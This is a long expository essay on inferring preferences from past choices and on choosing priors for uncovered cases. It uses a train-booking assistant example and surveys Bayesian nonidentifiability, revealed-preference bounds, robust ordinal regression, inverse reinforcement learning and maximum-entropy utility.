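# How to set initial preferences for situations that a record of past decisions does not cover

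## What does a record of past decisions leave undetermined?

Preference learning uses the choices a person or organisation has made to infer what they want, so that someone else, or a machine, can predict their choices or choose on their behalf. Transport planners use it to forecast demand for new services, economists to estimate how much risk a household will bear, and engineers to build robots and software for tasks whose goals are hard to write down. They all start from a record of past decisions and the options that were available each time. Eventually they meet an uncovered situation, which is an option or circumstance unlike any in the record. Predictions about it depend on assumptions made before anyone looked at the data. Choosing those assumptions, and deciding how far to trust the resulting predictions, are problems in statistics, economics and decision theory.

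Decision theory ordinarily takes a person's utility function (a rule giving each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers) as known and fixed. In 1975 the economist Richard Cyert and the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed adaptive utility, a theory in which people can be unsure of their own utility and learn it from experience. Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, credits them with introducing the idea and notes that it had received little attention since.

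Computer scientists have tried to infer utility functions from observed behaviour. Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit did so in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior* (2001). Nielsen and Jensen did so for influence diagrams, which are charts linking the choices, chance events and utilities in a decision problem, in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior* (2004). People rarely choose consistently enough for one utility function to explain everything they do, so Nielsen and Jensen treated the inconsistencies as random deviations from a true underlying function.

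Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goals behind a whole sequence of actions. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir) combines prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over possible goals. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, 2011) frames the problem as preference elicitation, which means finding out preferences by asking questions or observing choices. Its Bayesian method also applies to a much smaller case.

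### Forty day trains and one night train

A booking assistant, a program that picks trains for a traveller, has a record of 40 of the traveller's past choices. Each choice was between a faster, more expensive train and a slower, cheaper one. All the trains ran by day, and the journeys lasted between three and seven hours. The traveller took the faster train whenever it cost £12 or less per hour saved, and never when it cost £30 or more. No price in between came up. From these choices alone, the assistant can infer only that the traveller values an hour saved at somewhere between £12 and £30.

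Now the railway adds an overnight train, which costs £70 and takes 10 hours. The best day train on the same route costs £90 and takes 6 hours. Which should the assistant book?

A utility function for this traveller, counted in pounds, might be:

utility = − price − w × hours + c × (1 if the traveller sleeps aboard, 0 if not)

The number w is the value of an hour, and c is the value of sleeping aboard. The value c could be positive, since a night on the train saves a hotel room, or negative, since some people lie awake. Separating w from c follows ordinary practice in transport research. *Mode Choice for Leisure Travel in Europe* (Roth, Schwab and Hintermann, 2025) surveyed 1,073 people in Switzerland and estimated that travellers by day train would pay about 15 to 17 Swiss francs to save an hour. It put any general liking for a means of transport into a separate constant.

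The night train's utility minus the day train's is 20 − 4w + c, because the night train is £20 cheaper, takes four hours longer and has a bed. It is the better booking if c is above 4w − 20, which is £28 when an hour is worth £12 and £100 when an hour is worth £30. The choice therefore depends on c, and none of the traveller's past choices involved it.

A Bayesian system handles this by updating a prior, which is the set of probabilities the assistant gives to possible utility functions (here, to pairs of w and c) before it uses the record. The likelihood is how probable the recorded choices are under a given utility function. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they total 1. This gives the posterior, which is the set of probabilities after the assistant uses the record.

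For the likelihood, researchers often assume that people choose better options more often but not always. In the form that Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, use, the probability of choosing option a from a set of options S is

P(a) = exp(β × utility of a) ÷ sum of exp(β × utility of b) over every b in S

where β measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very large β it is practically free of error. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic clean, that this traveller never errs. The likelihood of the 40 choices is then 1 for any w between £12 and £30 and 0 for any other. If the assistant started with every w from £0 to £60 equally probable, it ends with every w from £12 to £30 equally probable, and its average estimate falls from £30 to £21. For w, the record has done its job.

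### Four kinds of gap

Any record of real choices has gaps. *Combining sources of data* (2015), a chapter of the textbook *Applied Choice Analysis*, explains that such data describe only alternatives that exist, so a model estimated from them carries over the existing levels of each feature and the existing correlations between features. The gaps can be of four kinds, and the record helps more with some than with others.

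A record of past decisions does not determine preferences about values outside the range it covers. The traveller's past train trips took three to seven hours, and the night train takes ten. The formula uses the same w for the tenth hour as for the fourth. This is a natural guess, but many people would find the last three hours much worse than the first three.

A new combination of familiar features is a less obvious gap in the record. Say some trains in the record left before seven in the morning and some involved a change, but none did both. The assistant can estimate the nuisance of each but not whether the two add up, because a missed connection at dawn may be worse than the sum. The problem is harder when two features always occurred together. If every fast train in the record was also new, then the £12 to £30 is a price for speed and newness together, and the assistant cannot tell from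 the data how much of it applies to a slow new train. Choice Modelling Academy's *Revealed and stated preference data* (2025), a set of course slides, lists little variation and high correlation among the drawbacks of data on real choices.

The record also can't show how a traveller values a feature that never varied. Every day train had open coaches, so the traveller's opinion of them adds the same amount to both sides of each comparison and cancels out. It no longer cancels when one option is a compartment with a door, and that difference may matter a good deal. In *Willingness to use night trains for long-distance travel*, Heufke Kantelaar, Molin and colleagues (2022) asked 804 travellers in the Netherlands about night trains and found that comfort was an important influence on the choice, in particular the number of people sharing the compartment.

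Finally, the record does not determine the value of a new kind of outcome, such as sleeping aboard. No recorded option included it, so we cannot extrapolate its value from smaller amounts or add it up from known parts. The terms for an open coach and a bed both cancel from every comparison, but the traveller has at least put up with open coaches 40 times and has no recorded experience of a bed.

The night train falls into all four gaps. Even the value of an hour may not carry over unchanged from day trains, since Roth and colleagues put it slightly lower on night trains, at 13 to 14 francs. With only one night train to judge, c can account for all of these differences, but it then reflects their combined effect rather than just a liking for beds.

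### Never offered and refused

The record contains no journey by night train, which is evidence of dislike only if the traveller could have taken one. If the traveller had once turned down this same night train for this same day train, the assistant could conclude that c is below 4w − 20, and so below £100. If no night train was running, its absence from the record is not evidence about c. A list of tickets bought doesn't show whether a night train was available, so the record has to include the options as well as the choice.

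Economists have studied choices when the record doesn't show which options people had. In *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences*, Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2021) note that a choice from only one option reveals nothing about preferences. They write that researchers most commonly assume, often without saying so, that everyone chose from the full list of options or from some known part of it. For data on car insurance, they instead assumed only that each household had some minimum number of options. More than three in four households had picked a deductible (the part of a claim they pay themselves) that the model could explain only if they had chosen from less than the full list.

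A person can also choose without noticing every available option. Freedman and colleagues describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared it with a cheaper, larger packet will infer that the shopper prefers flashy wrapping, high prices and fewer peanuts.

They tested the same mistake in simulation. In one small grid world, a simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed that the person had also considered and rejected a route that kept clear of the lava. Reaching the goal was worth 2 units of reward, and the robot earned 0.666 units less than it would have if it had known the person's true options. They designed that grid to show the problem. Across randomly generated sets of options, the median loss was zero, so the mistake is often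 harmless. Losses were largest when the robot wrongly believed that the person's best option was available to them and also overlooked options that the person did have.

The sum in the likelihood formula runs over the options in S. If S mistakenly includes this night train alongside the day train that the traveller took, c enters the calculation. If the traveller makes no errors, a single false refusal on the terms above makes the booking assistant certain that the night train is the worse booking, whatever it believed before.

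### Why the prior for c survives

Suppose the options are recorded correctly. Every one of them had a 0 in the "sleeps aboard" column, so c is multiplied by zero wherever it appears in the likelihood. The probability of the data given w and c is just the probability of the data given w. Split the joint prior into p(w) × p(c | w), the second factor being what the assistant believes about c for each possible value of w. Bayes' theorem then gives

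p(w, c | data) = p(data | w) × p(w) × p(c | w) ÷ p(data)

The factors that involve only w and the data make up the posterior for w, so this is

p(w, c | data) = p(w | data) × p(c | w)

and adding up over all values of w leaves

p(c | data) = ∫ p(c | w) p(w | data) dw

The assistant's updated belief about c is the average of its original beliefs about c at each value of w, p(c | w), weighted by the updated probabilities for w. If w and c are independent in the prior, p(c | w) is the same at every w, so the new weights don't change the average and p(c | data) = p(c).

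Statisticians call a quantity like c nonidentifiable. In *The Bayesian Way*, Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes (2025) give Philip Dawid's formal definition and note that c meets it if and only if the likelihood does not depend on c. Non-Bayesian methods have the same difficulty. In *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, Florens and Simoni (2021) recall Joseph Kadane's 1974 observation that identification is a property of the likelihood, which is the same in Bayesian and non-Bayesian statistics.

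More data of the same sort will not help determine c either. Sosa and colleagues work through the textbook case of estimating an unknown number from repeated noisy readings. If the prior has the same variance as a single reading, it gets 1/41 of the weight in the estimate after 40 readings and almost none after 4,000. The prior's influence on the estimate of w also fades as choices accumulate. But if w and c are independent, the choices provide no information about c, so its estimate depends entirely on the prior, however many choices are recorded.

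Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, found the same limit in sequential decisions. Even with infinite data, several reward functions can fit an expert's behaviour equally well. For example, the reward for a step that the environment makes impossible, such as taking a night train that does not run, can have any value without changing the fit.

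The assistant also cannot avoid the problem by declining to hold a view. It might try to be completely neutral by spreading its belief evenly over every possible sum of money, without limit, but such a prior does not add up to 1. Sosa and colleagues cite a result showing that the joint posterior will not add up to 1 either, unless the prior for c given w does. The assistant would then have no usable probabilities for c, however long the record.

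### Same fit, opposite bookings

Suppose two assistants have the same prior for w but different priors for c. Assistant A's prior for c is a bell curve centred on £0 with a standard deviation of £20, on the assumption that a bed on a train is worth about as much as a seat. Assistant B's has the same standard deviation but is centred on £90, because a night aboard saves a hotel bill. Both priors are reasonable, since Heufke Kantelaar and colleagues allowed €120 for a hotel night when they priced the alternatives in their survey, but also found that sharing a compartment matters a lot.

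Both assistants give the 40 recorded choices together the same probability, 0.3, which is the share of the range from £0 to £60 that lies between £12 and £30. They therefore cannot be distinguished by how well they fit the record. Yet A expects the night train to be £64 worse than the day train, with about a 1 in 100 chance of being the better booking, while B expects it to be £26 better, with about a 4 in 5 chance of being the better booking.

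The assistants could instead link c to w. One plausible assumption is that the traveller loses nothing by spending hours asleep, so the bed makes up for the night train's four extra hours and c averages 4w. Another is that people whose time is worth the most suffer most from a bad night, so c averages, say, 60 − 3w. The record also has a probability of 0.3 under either assumption.

| Prior for c | Average c before the record | Average c after the record | Night train minus day train, on average |
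|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of w, centred on £0 | £0 | £0 | −£64 |
| Independent of w, centred on £90 | £90 | £90 | +£26 |
| Averages 4w | £120 | £84 | +£20 |
| Averages 60 − 3w | −£30 | −£3 | −£67 |

In the lower two rows c moves, so in a sense the assistant has learned something about night trains from day trains. But the same 40 choices lowered c by £36 under one link and raised it by £27 under the other, and no choice in the record could have shown either link to be wrong. Florens and Simoni give an extreme version, in which the data reveal only the sum of two unknown numbers and a prior that sets the two equal makes both identifiable. They call this kind of identification artificial. Sosa and colleagues quote "there is no Bayesian free lunch", an older verdict on nonidentifiable models by the econometrician Dale Poirier.

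Some link is still needed, because without one nothing the traveller did by day could be evidence about the night train. But the reasons for choosing a particular link have to come from outside the record.

A badly wrong prior for c can also be harmless. While only day trains ran, every value of c led to the same bookings. Skalse and colleagues point out more generally that ambiguity does no harm as long as all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same outcome in use. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes, however, that many methods for learning rewards ignored the ambiguity, and that it became a practical problem when researchers tried to carry a learned reward over to a new environment. The booking assistant faces this problem once the night train enters the timetable.

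## What can past choices establish without a prior?

Assistants A and B disagreed about the night train only because they started with different priors. A third assistant could start without a prior and keep every utility function that fits the record. For this traveller, it would keep every value of an hour between £12 and £30, and any value for sleeping aboard. It would make a single prediction only where all the remaining functions give the same one, and report a range where they differ.

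The main argument for this policy is that picking one function is arbitrary. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) makes this argument about methods that rank options using a decision maker's past comparisons. When several utility functions fit those comparisons, an analyst has no good reason to prefer one. Asking the decision maker to choose doesn't help much, because most people find it hard to judge between the shapes of utility functions.

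A system can't predict choices without assuming something about how people choose. Blundell, Browning and Crawford wrote in their working paper *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2005, published in *Econometrica* in 2008) that without further assumptions, "literally anything that is logically possible is an admissible prediction". They therefore assumed that people choose consistently, which is weaker than assuming a formula for utility, and used British spending data to see how much they could predict from that assumption.

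### Revealed preference and the strong axiom

Revealed preference theory infers preferences from prices and purchases. If a household buys one basket of goods when it could have bought another for the same money or less, it directly reveals that it likes the chosen basket at least as much. In symbols, a household that buys basket q₁ at prices p₁ reveals this about basket q₂ if

p₁·q₁ ≥ p₁·q₂

where p·q is the total cost of basket q at prices p. Preferences also pass along chains. A household that reveals a preference for q₁ over q₂, and for q₂ over q₃, has revealed a preference for q₁ over q₃, even if q₃ was too expensive when it bought q₁.

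The strong axiom of revealed preference rules out contradictory choices. If a household's choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that it prefers basket q₁ to a different basket q₂, none of its choices can directly reveal that it prefers q₂ to q₁.

Suppose a household buys only bread and coffee. When a loaf costs £1 and a coffee £2, it buys six loaves and four coffees for £14. When the prices swap, it buys four loaves and six coffees, also for £14. Each time the other basket would have cost £16, so neither purchase reveals which basket the household prefers, and the axiom holds. If the household had instead bought the £16 basket each time, when it could have had the other for £14, the two purchases would contradict each other, because each would reveal a preference for a different basket.

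Blundell's (2017) lecture slides, *Consumer Behaviour and Revealed Preference*, present a theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat. A finite list of purchases satisfies a slightly weaker form of the axiom, which allows for ties between best baskets, exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced those purchases. An analyst can therefore check the purchases for contradictions instead of searching through every possible utility function.

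### A range for a new budget

In 1982 the economist Hal Varian showed how to turn this check into a prediction. Imagine that the household has already made its next purchase, add that purchase to the record, and see whether the longer record still satisfies the axiom. The baskets that pass make up the support set. For new prices p₀ and a new total budget x₀, it contains

every basket q₀ with no negative quantities, with p₀·q₀ = x₀, and for which q₀ and the record together satisfy the strong axiom.

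Suppose that bread and coffee now both cost £1 and the household has £10 to spend. If it buys a loaves, it buys 10 − a coffees. Both of the old baskets would cost exactly £10 at the new prices, so whatever the household buys now, it reveals that it likes the new basket at least as much as either of them. To avoid a contradiction, the new basket must not have been the cheaper one when the household bought an old one. At the prices of the bread-heavy basket this means

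a + 2 × (10 − a) ≥ 14, so a ≤ 6

and at the prices of the coffee-heavy basket

2a + (10 − a) ≥ 14, so a ≥ 4.

If the household's choices are consistent, two past purchases are enough to predict that it will buy between four and six loaves, without a formula for how much anyone likes bread.

The old baskets were informative partly because both cost exactly £10 at the new prices. Suppose the household had been richer when coffee was expensive, and had bought nine loaves and six coffees for £21. It could have bought any basket it can afford now for that amount, so it would have revealed a preference for the larger basket over all of them. That basket costs £15 today, so no purchase on a £10 budget could contradict the preference, and the upper limit of six loaves would disappear.

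Blundell, Browning and Crawford improved on Varian's method by estimating an expansion path for each set of prices, a curve showing how a household's purchases change as its total spending changes. From each path they took the basket that would cost exactly the new budget at the new prices. They proved that these baskets give the narrowest possible range if people don't buy less of any good as they spend more. Narrowing the range further requires data from more price levels, more theory, or a formula for preferences.

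A computer can find the smallest and largest possible purchase of each good by linear programming, a standard method for problems in which every condition restricts a weighted sum. If the new prices match a recorded set, only one basket is possible. If the record contradicts itself, no basket is consistent with it.

### Food prices in Britain, 1975 to 1999

For their main test, Blundell and colleagues used 25 years of the Family Expenditure Survey, which covered around 7,000 British households a year. They kept only couples with children and a car, to make the households fairly alike. This left between 1,421 and 1,906 households a year and 40,731 observations in total. The survey interviewed different families every year, so the record doesn't follow any one family's choices, and the predictions are for a type of household at a given level of spending.

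They divided spending into food, other nondurable goods, and services. Then they asked how much food a household with median spending would buy at each of 41 food prices, spaced half a percentage point apart from 10% below a central value to 10% above it, with the other two prices held fixed.

The bounds on food purchases were narrow in the middle of this range, where the survey years included many similar combinations of prices, but widened quickly towards the ends. Once the price of food had risen by more than 5%, Blundell and colleagues could not rule out that households would buy no food at all.

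A couple with children would not stop eating because food became 6% more expensive. This follows from general knowledge about people, which an analyst cannot use when relying only on recorded purchases and the assumption that choices are consistent. A prior that made zero food very improbable would do better than the bounds here, and few people would call it arbitrary.

Even the narrow bounds leave a lot of uncertainty about how strongly people respond to prices. Blundell and colleagues considered a 1% fall in the price of food from its 1985 level. For households a quarter of the way up the spending distribution, the data were consistent with anything from no change in food purchases to a rise of about 1%. For households three quarters of the way up, the range was from no change to about 3%. A tax official could not determine from these bounds alone whether people respond to food prices at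 all.

In his lecture slides, Blundell describes two standard criticisms of revealed preference: its predictions are imprecise when the data fit the theory, and it does not account for changing tastes when the data do not fit. He argues that newer methods have answered both. The British results largely support him on precision for prices well inside the recorded range, but the criticism of imprecision still holds for situations the record does not cover.

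### When a nearby case adds nothing

The similarity between past and new circumstances can be a poor guide to how much a past choice can contribute. Blundell and colleagues show this in an example with three goods, where the new prices are 0.5, 0.5 and 1 and the budget is 3. Three existing observations together imply that the household will buy at least 2.27 units of the first two goods combined, and at least 0.80 units of the second good.

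Suppose a fourth observation is added, in which the household bought one unit of the first good, one of the second and two of the third, and the first two prices were both higher than the new ones by the same tiny amount. At those prices, the new basket must cost at least as much as the basket the household bought, so it must contain at least 2 units of the first two goods combined. The first three observations already implied at least 2.27, so the fourth adds nothing, however close its prices are to the new ones.

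If only the second price was higher, the same reasoning requires at least 1 unit of the second good. That raises the minimum from 0.80, and it does so whether the second price was 0.51 or 5. (The working paper writes the tiny change in prices as a cut, but a cut would make the fourth observation contradict the third.)

A new observation narrows the range exactly when some of the baskets still in the support set would have cost the same, at the newly observed prices, as the basket the household bought. The observation has to distinguish between predictions that are still possible. For the booking assistant, one choice between a day train and a night train, even on a distant route, would narrow the range of values the traveler might place on a bed, while another thousand choices among day trains could not.

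### Necessary and possible preferences

Supermarket baskets have prices and quantities, but many decisions involve a few distinct options scored on several criteria, such as a shortlist of job candidates or a set of trains. Robust ordinal regression applies the policy of keeping every function to decisions like these. The decision maker compares some pairs of familiar options, and the method keeps every utility function that reproduces the comparisons. It then sorts the remaining pairs using two definitions:

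- The decision maker necessarily prefers option a to option b if a is at least as good as b under every utility function that fits.
- The decision maker possibly prefers a to b if a is at least as good as b under at least one utility function that fits.

Greco and colleagues developed this by generalising UTA, an older method that used only one of the functions that fit. Before the decision maker has compared any options, a necessary preference exists only where one option is at least as good as the other on every criterion. For nearly every other pair, preference is possible in both directions. Each informative comparison then adds necessary preferences and removes possible ones. *Ordinal regression revisited* describes this process as a dialogue in which people see what their comparisons imply and can add to or correct them. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic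 Ordinal Regression* (2024) uses the same two definitions and tests each pair of options with linear programming.

The booking assistant can use them too, with w (the value of an hour) between £12 and £30 and no limits on c (the value of sleeping aboard).

| Choice | Gain in utility | Range of the gain | Does the traveller prefer it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay £10 to save an hour | w − 10 | £2 to £20 | Necessarily |
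| Pay £20 to save an hour | w − 20 | −£8 to £10 | Possibly |
| Pay £35 to save an hour | w − 35 | −£23 to −£5 | No |
| Take the night train instead of the day train | 20 − 4w + c | No limits | Possibly |

The assistant can book the faster train at £10 an hour without asking. At £20 an hour, it can detect that the record doesn't settle the choice and that the answer would be useful. The record establishes nothing about the night train, since a large enough c makes it the better booking at every value of w and a small enough c makes it the worse one.

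Some comparisons between night trains are still possible. If two differ only in price, the traveller must prefer the cheaper one, because c cancels. The formula also implies that the traveller would pay £10 extra for a night train that arrives an hour sooner. This is much less believable, since a sleeping passenger may be glad of the extra hour. Every function that fits the past choices gives this result because they all treat an hour asleep like an hour awake.

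The method of Greco and colleagues lets the value of each criterion follow any curve, not only a straight line, as long as the value never falls when the score improves. The tenth hour of a journey could therefore be far worse than the fourth. The method still adds the criteria together, so it cannot represent a traveller who minds an early start only when the journey also involves a change. It also requires a complete list of criteria, and whether more or less of each one is better.

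Under either requirement, the analyst can decide the booking just by drawing up the list, without any evidence or assigned probabilities. If the analyst leaves sleeping aboard off the list, the night train is treated as just a slow, cheap train. The gain from taking it then falls between −£100 and −£28, and the assistant concludes that the traveller necessarily prefers to go by day. If the analyst lists sleeping aboard as a drawback, c cannot be above zero and the conclusion is the same. The question stays open only if the analyst lists it as an advantage.

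### Many goals, the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem with whole sequences of actions. It looks for a reward function, a rule that scores each step, under which the observed behaviour would be a good way to collect reward. Many reward functions fit. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the field and explains that the various algorithms amount to different principles for picking one of them.

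Suppose a system has recorded journeys that pass through Crewe, a railway junction. One reward function gives the traveller a £5 bonus for taking a train into Crewe and a £5 penalty for taking a train out. Another gives neither. Everyone in the record who took a train into Crewe also took one out, so the bonus and penalty cancelled, and the two functions explain the journeys equally well. If a new timetable lets people end their trip in Crewe, the first function makes stopping there £5 more attractive than the second does, and the two can now predict different trips.

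Past choices can also fail to reveal a person's attitude to risk. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) proved that, even when an observer knows a person's rewards, the person's attitude to risk has no effect on their behaviour if nothing in the environment depends on chance. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a safe €50 and a gamble that pays either €150 or nothing. If the odds are even, someone who cares only about the average payoff takes the gamble, which is worth €75. Someone whose utility is the square root of the money takes the safe option, because √50 is about 7.1 and half of √150 is about 6.1. We can't tell from a record of riskless choices which of them will gamble.

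Lazzati and Metelli also proved that the problem persists even when the record includes chance. Some utility functions that fit a person's behaviour in one environment can mispredict it in another where the rewards, or the probabilities of what follows each action, are different.

Several researchers have responded by using a rule to choose a single reward function. The review traces one such rule to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 proposed choosing the reward under which the expert's behaviour beats every alternative by a clear margin. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) calls margin rules heuristics with little justification outside the application they were made for, and proposes choosing the reward that minimises average error instead. But averaging over the reward functions that fit the expert's behaviour requires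 a weight for each one, and choosing those weights is much like choosing a prior.

Where possible, it is better to watch the person in more than one environment. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) note in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that earlier work found two sufficiently different environments were enough to settle what a single one leaves open. They designed a system that chooses where to watch next, first going through the available environments in turn and then asking for demonstrations where it has the most left to learn. In their experiments, it learned a reward that carried over to new environments as well as those learned by other methods, with as little as a fifth of the demonstrations.

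Their guarantee assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how noisily the expert chooses. It also covers only what demonstrations in the available environments can reveal about the reward. In other environments, an error may remain that no further demonstrations can remove.

### What consistency takes for granted

A system that keeps every consistent preference still assumes that the person's preferences never changed during the record. Blundell and colleagues found that no stable set of preferences could account for all 25 years of their households' spending. To make the record consistent, they had to adjust food purchases in the earliest years upwards by around 15%, and the adjustment shrank steadily to almost nothing by 1980. The deviations before 1980 were statistically significant and followed a trend rather than scattering as random errors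 would. Blundell and colleagues interpreted them as a drift in tastes away from food, stronger among households that spent more, though they noted that the quality of other goods may have improved.

The test did not reject stable preferences for the data from 1980 onwards. If preferences had been stable, deviations as large as those observed would have occurred about 16% of the time. Dropping the earlier years barely changed the bounds for small price movements. A system with one person's record can't drop old data as easily, because it has far fewer choices to test and can't easily distinguish a change of taste from a mistake.

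A single mistaken choice can leave no utility function that fits the whole record. Suppose the traveller once took the slow train when the fast one cost only £8 per hour saved. No value of w between £12 and £30 fits that choice, and no value outside that range fits the others. The analyst can ask the traveller to reconsider, or can accept functions that nearly fit, but then someone has to decide how large a misfit to allow. If the system allows for mistakes of any size, as the likelihood formula does, every value of w becomes possible again and only probabilities distinguish them.

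An apparent slip may also be a sensible response to news. The traveller may have heard that the fast line was closed. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives the example of a chief executive who pays for the first round of a project and then abandons it. Never starting would have been better whether the project was good or bad, so the decision looks incompetent. But it makes sense if the executive got good news before the first round and bad news after it.

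They also show that an observer can sometimes learn about preferences without knowing what the person knew. Suppose a firm can bet on one of two technologies now, earning 5 if it is right and 3 if it is wrong, or wait and earn a fraction δ of the same amounts. If it bet now by tossing a coin, it would earn 4 on average, whichever technology is right. Waiting can earn at most 5δ. So if a rational firm waits, δ must be at least 0.8, whatever the firm believed and whatever it expected to find out. This conclusion follows from a single choice and needs no prior over the firm's beliefs. But the observer must know the payoffs of every option, and the assistant doesn't know the payoff of a night in a bunk.

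A system can use a rule such as minimax regret to choose from a set of preferences without probabilities, but the rule gives no answer while c has no limits. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible loss, compared with the best alternative, is smallest. Without limits on c, either train could turn out to be the wrong booking by any amount of money. Before it can choose, the assistant needs at least a highest and a lowest believable value for a night aboard, which a record of 40 daytime trains does not provide.

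## What should be assumed when almost nothing is known?

Suppose the traveller supplies the two missing limits by saying that sleeping in a berth instead of sitting up all night is worth between £1 and £100 to them. The booking assistant must then assign probabilities to the values in that range, with no reason to favour any of them.

The traditional answer is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to alternatives that nothing distinguishes. *Nonparametric Predictive Inference* (Coolen, 2015) presents a version from the philosopher Jon Williamson, in which a person's lack of knowledge should itself determine their degrees of belief, so someone who knows only that an experiment has two possible outcomes should give each a probability of 1/2. But a berth could have any of thousands of values, and there is more than one way to treat the alternatives in such a range equally.

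### Uniform on which scale?

The most obvious prior makes every pound of the range equally probable. The chance that the berth is worth more than £20 is then

(100 − 20) ÷ (100 − 1) = 81%.

But people often think about prices in proportions, so that going from £1 to £2 feels like as big a step as going from £50 to £100. A prior that is uniform in the logarithm of the value gives equal probability to equal ratios, which makes the range from £1 to £10 as probable as the range from £10 to £100. The chance that the berth is worth more than £20 is now

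ln(100 ÷ 20) ÷ ln(100 ÷ 1) = 35%.

The berth's average value is £50.50 under the first prior and about £21.50 under the second. If a berth costs £30 more than a seat on the same night train, an assistant with the first prior books the berth and one with the second books the seat.

The physicist Segev BenZvi gives the general rule in a set of lecture notes. If y is another way of measuring x, then

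p(y) = p(x) × |dx/dy|

so a prior that is flat in x is also flat in y only when dx/dy is constant, as it is when we convert pounds into francs. Schwarz, in *Simplicity and indifference*, illustrates the problem with a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The chance that the next cube has a side shorter than 1 centimetre is 1/2 if all lengths are equally probable, and 1/8 if all volumes are.

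Some statisticians prefer the logarithmic scale for quantities that must be positive, because it gives the same answers in any currency. But it is very sensitive to the lower limit. If the traveller had said a berth was worth at least a penny instead of at least a pound, the chance that it is worth more than £20 would fall from 35% to 17%. With the first prior, the chance would barely change. The logarithmic scale also rules out zero and negative values, although some people would pay to avoid a berth.

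An analyst can defend either prior, but only by making a claim about travellers, for example that their valuations of a berth differ by ratios rather than by fixed amounts. The assistant's original prior for the value of an hour, uniform from £0 to £60, also rested on such a claim. That claim mattered less because 40 choices then narrowed the range, whereas there are no choices to correct the prior for the berth.

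### Maximum-entropy utility

A related idea applies indifference to the utility function itself. Abbas (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Utility*, proposed a way to assign utilities when the decision maker has ranked the possible outcomes and revealed little else. Give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The steps between neighbouring outcomes are then never negative and add up to 1, just as probabilities do. Abbas therefore measures how evenly the steps are spread with entropy, a formula from information theory:

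H = −(Δ₁ ln Δ₁ + Δ₂ ln Δ₂ + …)

where Δ₁, Δ₂ and so on are the steps. The analyst picks the utilities with the highest H among those that agree with everything known about the decision maker.

If the analyst knows only the ranking, H is highest when all the steps are equal. Five outcomes then get utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The result is the same if the analyst treats every possible set of steps as equally probable and takes the average. In *An Information Theory For Preferences*, Abbas calls this use of equal steps the principle of insufficient preference, after Laplace's principle of insufficient reason.

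The method joins known points with straight lines, which works well for estimating the values between them. In one example, Kim is planning a party and has given a utility of 0.67 to $50 and 0.95 to $90, so the method estimates a utility of 0.81 for $70. Her actual utility follows an exponential curve that the analyst doesn't know, and its value at $70 is about 0.83.

With no known points between the worst and best amounts, the method draws a single straight line. This treats the decision maker as risk-neutral, valuing a gamble at its average payoff. Abbas considers this unbiased because it favours neither caution nor risk-taking, but it can differ greatly from the person's real preferences. In another of his examples, a cautious decision maker faces amounts between $0 and $1 million. An observer who knows only that range would expect her to want at least $500,000 in exchange for an even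 chance of $1 million or nothing. Under the utility function that Abbas gives her, she would accept about $197,000. Her choices between gambles add constraints that bend the line, and Abbas updates it with three such choices.

The utility function that maximum entropy produces depends on the scale used to measure outcomes. A function that is linear in pounds is curved in the logarithm of pounds. Abbas points out that another standard "uninformative" density, 1/x, produces logarithmic utility. An even chance of £1 or £100 is worth £50.50 under linear utility and £10 under logarithmic utility.

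When there are only a few outcomes, the result depends on how the analyst lists them. Suppose the traveller ranks four ways of spending a night, from worst to best: an overnight coach, a seat on the night train, a berth, and a hotel. The seat gets a utility of 1/3. If the analyst splits the berths into shared and private ones, there are five outcomes and the seat's utility drops to 1/4, even though the analyst has learned nothing new about seats. With four outcomes, the method predicts that the traveller would choose the seat over a gamble with a 30% chance of the hotel and a 70% chance of the coach, but with five it predicts that the traveller would take the gamble.

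The same thing happens when outcomes have several features. Abbas considers a patient who faces surgery and ranks combinations of consumption x and health y by the formula x^η × y, where η sets the trade-off between them. If η is 0.7, maximum entropy implies that the patient is risk-averse about consumption. Squaring the formula leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the exponent on x to 1.4, so maximum entropy now implies that the patient is risk-seeking about consumption.

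Abbas defends the method with the physicist Edwin Jaynes's principle that two problems with the same information should get the same answer. The difficulty is that pounds and logarithms of pounds carry the same information, and so do the formula and its square.

A variant called minimum cross-entropy lets the analyst choose a target shape and then stays as close to it as the known preferences allow. Abbas shows that the original method is the special case with a flat target. *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) applies these ideas to decisions with several criteria and notes that the choice of target controls the resulting attitude to risk. The target therefore acts like a prior and needs the same sort of justification.

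The night train poses a more basic problem. The method starts from a complete ranking of the outcomes, but the traveller's record does not show where a night aboard would rank.

### Learning one's own utility

The traveller may not know either, and Cyert and DeGroot's theory of adaptive utility allows for that.

Houlding and Coolen give the example of someone who cares about saving money and about speed but isn't sure how much each matters:

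utility = (1 − θ) × saving + θ × speed

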